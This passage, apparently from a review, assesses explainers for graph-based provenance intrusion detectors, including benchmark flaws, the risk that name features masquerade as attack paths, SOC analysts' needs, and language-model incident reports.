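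Only on THEIA did a learned model show a clear advantage. Theseus ranked attack processes far better than the other learned models, with an average precision of 0.551 against 0.088 for the next best. Lowering its alarm threshold to 60% of the original value raised its F1 to 0.623, more than twice the allowlist's, with fewer false alarms. However, that threshold comes from a sweep over the test data, so the result shows what Theseus could achieve rather than what a company could have expected in advance. THEIA also has the most complete text, whereas nearly 225,000 processes on CADETS share only 130 different command strings, which gives a richer model little to learn from.

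In CADETS, a known recording error affected a group of nodes. Guerra and colleagues left these nodes in the graph but excluded them from threshold setting and scoring. An explainer run on the same graph could still return edges from the affected group, and the explanation would be correct if the detector reacted to those edges. For THEIA, they used only the last stable period because earlier changes to the program that generated ordinary activity had altered what "normal" looked like.

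They excluded OpTC because its labels mark malicious events and network flows instead of processes. Each of the machines they considered also has only one attack scenario, so they could not use one attack for validation and another for testing. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about OpTC, the dataset used in the widest comparison of explainers.

Other audits suggest that the recordings make detection too easy. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, found that artificial background activity inflates the share of benign events that detectors classify correctly, and that conspicuous attacks inflate the share of attacks they catch. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, note that the benign activity in the DARPA recordings is scripted and repetitive. This kind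 of activity produced the desktop tool in PGExplainer's TRACE explanation. They also report undocumented differences between OpTC's training and test data, which a detector can learn as easily as it learns an attack.

Guerra and colleagues did not test the detectors used in the explainer studies. The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues used graph-level classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and *PROVEX* explains Kairos. Liu, Inam and colleagues included Kairos, as did Majorczyk and colleagues on OpTC, but neither group examined explanations. It is unknown how much the detectors in the explainer studies rely on names.

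### How a name can look like an attack path

If a detector does rely on names, explanations made only of edges can mislead:

1. The detector's score rises because a node has an unfamiliar name.
2. Message passing carries information about that name along the node's edges, so removing those edges lowers the score.
3. The explainer can give importance only to edges.
4. It therefore reports the effect of the name as the importance of the edges around the node.
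5. Attackers often bring in programs with unfamiliar names, and many of the edges around such a program belong to the attack.
6. The explanation can therefore look like an attack path even if the detector ignored what happened along it.

A second made-up detector for the web-server alert shows this. Each node has the value 1 if its name is unfamiliar and 0 otherwise. In one round of message passing, every node adds its neighbours' values to its own, and the detector's score is the sum of the resulting values. Suppose bash is the only unfamiliar name, because this server had never launched a shell before. Bash contributes 1 at its own node and 1 at each of its three neighbours, for a score of 4.

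Removing the shell launch, the file read or the outgoing connection lowers the score from 4 to 3, while removing the log entry or the page read doesn't change it. An explainer with a budget of three edges would therefore return e1, e2 and e3, with perfect precision and recall, even though this detector ignores event types and their order. If a newly installed backup program took the place of bash, the score would be the same and the "attack path" would look equally convincing. If nginx had also just started a log file with an unfamiliar name, removing e4 would lower the score by 1, and the log entry would tie with the attack edges.

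*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a trivial method such as returning a node's nearest neighbours matches the expected answer without reflecting how the network reached its prediction. The danger for an analyst is mostly in later alerts, because after seeing a correct attack path they may assume that the detector would recognise the same behaviour from a familiar program. An attacker who uses only programs already on the machine could then go unnoticed.

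The first premise is the weakest. The allowlist shows that names are enough to match a detector's benchmark score, but not that the detector uses them. Experiments with Theseus on THEIA give the premise some support. Adding counts of edges and neighbours lowered its average precision from 0.551 to 0.312, while leaving out process-creation events raised it to 0.650. Leaving out those events also changed which nodes the model saw in training, so the missing edges may not account for all of the gain. On the other three recordings, where text is sparser or more repetitive, adding the counts improved the ranking, but it remained poor.

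A direct way to test whether a detector relies on a name is to change the name and keep the edges. Replacing bash with a familiar program name in the second made-up detector lowers the score from 4 to 0. The edge-removal test in *PROVEX* does not show whether the edge from bash to /tmp/lib.so mattered because of the event itself or because of the file's unusual name. Replaying the events with the file renamed to match a familiar library would help show which.

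### Explaining names as well as edges

One option is to use an explainer that also masks node features. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* says explainers should find both important subgraphs and important features. *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* provides some evidence that this matters. On photographs, keeping only the 10% of edges that Grad-CAM ranked highest preserved 89% of predictions, compared with 74% for GNNExplainer and 58% for PGExplainer. Grad-CAM had no such lead on molecules or Reddit. The paper suggests that the objects in photographs may matter more than their connections, since a road may be enough to identify a street.

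GNNExplainer uses one feature mask for all nodes, so it could show that names matter but not which name. Illuminati weights each node's attributes separately, so it could identify bash. But setting either the attribute weights or the edge weight to zero blocks the same message, so the weights alone can't show whether the name or the connection mattered. The renaming test is still necessary to distinguish the two.

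ProvExplainer uses only graph structure in its explanations, because attackers can easily change names. Wu and colleagues make a similar case for structure. They compared small pieces of attack and benign graphs and found that attacks resembled each other in structure and differed from benign activity, while names and other attributes did not clearly separate the two. This is consistent with the allowlist's success on TRACE, because two malicious programs can both have unfamiliar names without having similar ones.

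The case for structure is a good reason to build detectors that ignore names. This objection doesn't apply to ProvExplainer's published results, because the detectors in that study had no information about names. But when a detector does use names, a decision tree limited to structure has the same problem as an edge mask. It could attribute the effect of unfamiliar names to a structural pattern that tends to occur with them, such as a program copying itself.

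## Whether explanations help security analysts

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) handle an organisation's alarms. They have to decide whether an alarm is real, where the attacker came in, what the attacker touched and what to stop. An edge ranking shows which events affected the detector's output, but this doesn't fully answer any of these questions. For the web-server alert, for example, an explainer might return the shell launch (e1), the file read (e2) and the harmless log entry (e4) as the most faithful set of three edges.

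| Decision | What the three edges offer | What the analyst still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the alarm real? | nginx launched a shell | whether an administrator's script ever does this on the server |
| Where did the attacker enter? | nginx was involved | which request exploited it, and when |
| What did the attacker touch? | /etc/passwd | whether its contents left the machine |
| What should the company stop? | the shell | the outside address to block |

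### What an edge ranking leaves out

Rankings sort events by weight instead of time. The sample output in *PROVEX* also merges repeated events. It lists nginx launching bash with a weight of 0.85 and a count of 12, and bash contacting an outside address with a weight of 0.72 and a count of 5. To judge whether data left the machine, an analyst needs to know if any of those five connections came after bash read a sensitive file, which the counts don't show. The log has a timestamp for every event, so software could easily print the selected events in order.

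A weight also doesn't show why an event is unusual. Dhanuka and Rastogi describe a future dashboard with notes such as "never observed before", but their explainers don't produce them. Software could generate this note without an explainer by counting how often the server launched a shell in the training data. The sample output also labels its top three edges "Execution", "Persistence" and "Exfiltration", although GraphMask, which ranked them, returns only weights.

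An explanation may omit stages of an attack that the detector did not need. In Wu and colleagues' example of a TRACE attack, a malicious browser extension called pass_mgr launched a program called gtcache, which contacted the attacker's server and searched for sensitive files. Removing the two edges that connected pass_mgr to a shell and to gtcache cancelled the alarm, but removing other interactions with gtcache did not. The two edges are a sensible place to intervene, but an analyst who wants the server's address has to trace what gtcache did next.

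Sometimes an explainer gives many edges similar scores. For one very complex event, VA-TGExplainer rated several edges as moderately important, and Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest showing only the top two when this happens. Their rule of thumb treats scores above 0.7 as critical and scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate. But if five edges score between 0.51 and 0.55, showing only two hides three that score almost as high. Showing all five as a group would be more accurate, though it would give the analyst more to read.

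An explanation can also correctly show why the detector raised a false alarm. After the attack on the CADETS machine, Kairos flagged some rare but benign events, and the explanation pointed to a system maintenance process behaving atypically. Dhanuka and Rastogi argue that this still helps, because the analyst can see that the model reacted only to uncommon maintenance. But the analyst must first recognise the process and know that the maintenance was legitimate. Malware often takes the name of a trusted program, so an attack could produce a very similar explanation.

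### What analysts say they need

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The practitioners divided false positives into "false alarms", which have no security event behind them, and "benign triggers", which correctly report something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs. They attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

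The maintenance process is close to a benign trigger, since something unusual did happen. An edge ranking can expose a false alarm if the highlighted events are clearly unrelated to security. The ranking is less useful for a benign trigger, because the information an analyst needs may be in a maintenance calendar or a list of approved exceptions instead of the provenance graph.

Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Fifteen said they often have to judge whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Fifteen also agreed that keeping up with network configuration changes is difficult but necessary for diagnosing alerts. From the interviews, the researchers derived five properties of a useful alarm: reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. A post-hoc explainer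 mainly helps make alarms explainable.

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners about machine-learning tools and described four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a verdict, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the flagged object's own history. Edge rankings are an example of the first kind. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, while two thought none would meet their needs.

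The participants wanted explanations for two different purposes. Ten wanted to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Most explanation research serves the first purpose. For the second, participants asked for information that no edge ranking contains:

- **Immediate actions:** which addresses and ports to block so that the attacker can't reach other machines.
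- **A timeline:** what happened, in what order, and which users it affected.
- **Past cases:** similar recent events, ideally from the same network, and how colleagues responded to them.
- **The attacker:** who is behind the attack, and whether they chose the organisation deliberately.
- **A summary for managers:** a report that non-specialists can follow.

The participants also expected problems. One worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Another knew of no one who reacts to an alert without investigating it first, so an explanation saves time only if it shortens that investigation. Suggested actions are riskier than general explanations because a wrong action can do damage. Suggestions may also be redundant, since one participant's SOC already had approved instructions for common incidents. Most participants saw wrong verdicts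 as a key reason organisations hold back from using these tools, and they considered false positives a serious problem.

These interviews record what people expect to find useful, which may differ from what improves their decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a study in which 12 SOC employees were shown real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' verdicts were correct in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly. An explainer might therefore help analysts document a decision without improving it. It could also give them a convincing justification for a wrong decision.

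### Measuring actionability without analysts

Mukherjee and colleagues evaluate ProvExplainer with a "human actionability" metric, but they compute it from the graph without involving any people. For each documented attack entity v, they take the explanation node matched to it, u(v), and count the edges on the shortest path between the two:

distance = (1/N) · Σ d(u(v), v), summed over all N documented entities

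A lower distance should mean that an analyst starts closer to the attack.

| Data | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | ProvExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 3.29 | 2.60 | 2.36 | 2.18 |
| Enterprise and supply-chain attacks | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Fileless malware | 2.04 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.34 |

ProvExplainer has the lowest distance on all three, although SubgraphX's is only 0.18 steps higher on the DARPA data. The distance metric gives credit for near misses, unlike precision and recall.

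But the number of steps is a poor measure of effort. A busy web server can be one step from a thousand files, compared with perhaps two for a small script. Shared libraries also put unrelated programs only two steps apart, which is closer than any method's average on the DARPA data. Without the distance for randomly chosen nodes, it is hard to tell how good a distance of 2.18 is.

The result also depends on how the explanation's nodes are matched to the attack's, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not specify a rule. Suppose the documented entities in the web-server alert are bash, /etc/passwd and the outside address, and an explainer returns nginx, bash and the access log. The distance is 1.67 if each returned node can match only one entity, but 0.67 if bash can match all three. That difference is larger than all but one of ProvExplainer's leads in the table.

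Dhanuka and Rastogi evaluated PROVEX through their own analysis and feedback from peers, without a formal user study. They judged its report more useful than a raw alert that lists only anomalous windows. However, Kairos already produces a summary graph, which has just 26 edges on CADETS. The useful comparison would be between that graph with and without an explanation.

### NoDoze and DepImpact

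Analysts can also shorten an alert without explaining a neural network. The triage tools NoDoze and DepImpact rank activity using statistics such as event frequency and the weight of the paths between events. Wu and colleagues compared them with ProvX, using a budget of 30 edges. The ProvX figures in this comparison match its results on CADETS with the GraphSAGE detector.

| Method | Hit rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
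|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.266 | 0.399 |
| DepImpact | 0.964 | 0.947 | 0.364 | 0.493 |
| ProvX | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.307 | 0.453 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that ProvX significantly outperforms DepImpact and NoDoze in locating attacks with certainty. ProvX has the highest hit rate and precision of the three, but DepImpact has higher recall and F1 than ProvX. The hit rates are consistent with a test of 28 alerts in which ProvX missed none, DepImpact one and NoDoze three, so ProvX's lead over DepImpact on this measure would be a single alert.

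The figures for ProvX and DepImpact are also hard to reconcile. If both had returned 30 edges for the same alerts, ProvX's precision would mean that an average of only 0.6 edges per list were not attack edges. Replacing those with attack edges could raise average recall by at most 0.02, but DepImpact's recall is almost 0.06 higher. The list lengths, the alerts or the counting method must therefore have differed. The comparison can't show which method is better, but it gives little reason to think that finding attack edges on CADETS requires an explanation of the detector.

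Wu and colleagues also estimate how much work ProvX saves. They say other detectors flag 62,125 to 95,000 entities on TRACE, which would take ten analysts 6.9 to 11.2 months to review. The lower figure works out at 300 entities a day, the number of complete alerts they say such a team can handle, but checking one file usually takes much less work than investigating a whole alert. ProvX's output takes little work to review because the budget fixes it at 30 edges, and 30 random edges would take the same work to read.

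### How little the tests cover false alarms

The ProvX comparison covers only alerts on real attacks. The graph-distance metric can't score a false alarm, because a false alarm has no attack entities to measure the distance to. PROVEX describes its maintenance example but doesn't report how often such cases occur.

This is a serious omission because false alarms take up so much of an analyst's time. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that analysts consider over 51% of alerts false. At 17,000 alerts a week and ten edges per explanation, the explanations for false alarms would contain roughly 87,000 edges a week. An explainer could help analysts dismiss these alarms faster, or it could slow them down by making ordinary activity look suspicious.

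### Improving the detector's output instead

Some researchers think the better solution is a detector with less output to explain. Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *ORTHRUS*, argue that companies are reluctant to adopt provenance detectors because of their low "quality of attribution". They use this term for how much effort an analyst needs to investigate the output, find the root cause, understand the consequences and dismiss false alarms. Their detector, Orthrus, tries to reduce that effort in four steps, which Bilot and Pasquier describe:

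1. It scores events by prediction error, as Kairos does.
2. It flags nodes that score above the highest error in a separate set of validation data.
3. It splits the flagged nodes into two clusters and keeps the higher-scoring one. If five nodes score 5.1, 5.3, 5.4, 11.8 and 12.2, it reports the last two.
4. It traces dependencies from these nodes to recover more of the attack, drawing on the work behind DepImpact, and produces a short summary graph.

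Even without the fourth step, Orthrus found at least one node of every attack in six DARPA datasets, with fewer false positives than the five detectors it was compared with. The fourth step added more attack nodes while keeping false positives low. Jiang and colleagues report that it cuts the number of nodes an analyst must inspect by several orders of magnitude. But like ProvExplainer's metric, this counts parts of a graph and doesn't measure how long an analyst takes.

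Bilot and Pasquier argue that a practical detector should find every attack with few false positives but doesn't need to find every node involved. That standard is reasonable for raising an alarm, but an investigation also needs context, and Guerra and colleagues found that several detectors reveal an attack without providing enough.

Orthrus did much worse on data from real companies. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on logs from two commercial security services that together cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. In one real attack, the attackers exploited weak database passwords to install cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud machines. On the machine the researchers tested, Orthrus found an average of 9 of the 31,729 malicious nodes over ten runs, with 9 false positives. In another attack, which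 had begun before anyone installed a detector, it found none of the 16 malicious nodes. Xiao and colleagues used each detector's default settings, so tuning might have improved these results.

For the mining attack, they also counted how many different entities the flagged nodes represented. The same program can appear as many nodes because each run creates a new process.

| Detector | All flagged nodes | Distinct entities among them | Entities that belong to the attack | Attack nodes per attack entity |
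|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodlink | 67,146 | 433 | 112 | 244 |
| Magic | 127,654 | 9,979 | 125 | 118 |
| Kairos | 27,646 | 11,256 | 156 | 13 |
| Flash | 8,481 | 8,481 | 113 | 1 |
| Orthrus | 6 | 6 | 0 | – |

Nodlink, which looks for unusual processes, flagged about 244 nodes for each attack entity. An analyst could spend hours checking correct alarms and keep finding the same program. Grouping flagged nodes by entity requires no explainer and would reduce Nodlink's list from 67,146 nodes to 433 entries, but it would not change Flash's list.

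False alarms were common on a machine whose activity changed every day. With no attack under way, Magic, Flash and Nodlink each flagged more than 23% of benign activity as malicious, while Orthrus stayed below 1% and Kairos below 12%. Many of the alarms had ordinary causes. For example, the Windows program svchost.exe ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and every one was a false positive. In another case, a user downloaded many images during an online meeting.

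Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping processes with similar activity and treating frequent ones as benign. They estimate that checking one process per group would cut manual work by two-thirds. However, treating frequent activity as benign could hide an attack that repeats itself, as the mining software did. Xiao and colleagues note that removing false positives without losing attacks still needs research.

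### Written reports from language models

A language model can turn log evidence into a report that answers more of an analyst's questions. Xiao and colleagues gave one the command lines that the attacker had disguised with Base64 encoding in the mining attack. The model decoded the text, explained what each part did and identified the download of a known mining script. It also extracted the script's name and the address of the attacker's server, and recommended next steps. The researchers then built an agent that can also consult threat intelligence and information about other entities.

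The report describes the attack without showing why the detector raised the alarm. The model would describe the command the same way even if the detector had reacted to something irrelevant, so the report can't help engineers check whether the detector works properly. That may not matter to an analyst deciding what to block, because the server's address is the kind of detail that participants in the study by Mink and colleagues asked for.

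This single example doesn't show how often such reports contain mistakes. Models can produce false links between events, and an attacker who controls a command line could add text designed to distort the model's output. A safer design would attach the supporting log entry to each claim, so the analyst can check the claim before blocking anything. The final judgement would still depend on local knowledge, such as whether an unfamiliar script belongs to the company's administrators.

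Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Knowledge is All You Need* that provenance detectors still require manual work because they fail to combine different kinds of knowledge. This argument favors language models, which can combine threat reports with log evidence. It also suggests that better explanations of the graph alone would solve only part of the problem.

Even correct reports may not improve decisions much, because the participants in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* already gave the right verdict most of the time. Reports might help more with justifying verdicts, which participants struggled to do, or with finding the remaining stages of an attack.

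### The case for explainers

Defenders of explainers can reply that explanations can help produce the better detectors critics want, because cleaner output still doesn't show why an alarm was raised. Orthrus may return a short summary graph, but its engineers still need to know what caused a false alarm. Explaining the 2,000 svchost.exe alarms could reveal their common cause, and a single change to the training data might then remove them all.

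The industrial results also weaken the case for fixing the detector first. Orthrus raised few false alarms but missed almost everything in both real attacks. Nodlink found 86% of the malicious processes in the mining attack but also produced about 40,000 false positives. A company might reasonably choose the more sensitive detector and look for help sorting its alarms. No one has yet shown that an explainer would sort them better than grouping by entity does.

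Explainers can also be combined with the alternatives. GNNExplainer or ProvX could select a few events that influenced the detector, and a dependency-tracing tool could follow them back to the entry point and forward to the files and addresses involved. Software could then order the events and show how often each had occurred before. Wu and colleagues present ProvX as support for human decisions. They recommend keeping the full set of alerts for later review and testing any automatic blocking in a trial mode first.

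Explainers are currently easiest to justify as tools for the engineers who build and maintain detectors, because they are designed for checking models. Their value to front-line analysts is still unproven, since the studies of ProvExplainer, ProvX and PROVEX did not measure anyone's performance during an investigation.

A suitable trial would give analysts the same alerts in three forms: the detector's own summary, the summary with an explanation, and the summary with a list of the rarest events that is as long as the explanation. Researchers would measure how long each decision took, whether it was correct and which attack stages the analyst missed. The third form would show whether any benefit came from explaining the detector or just from a shorter list to read. At least half of the alerts should be false, as in a real SOC, and some of the explanations should be deliberately wrong, to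 measure how often a wrong explanation leads analysts to dismiss a real attack.
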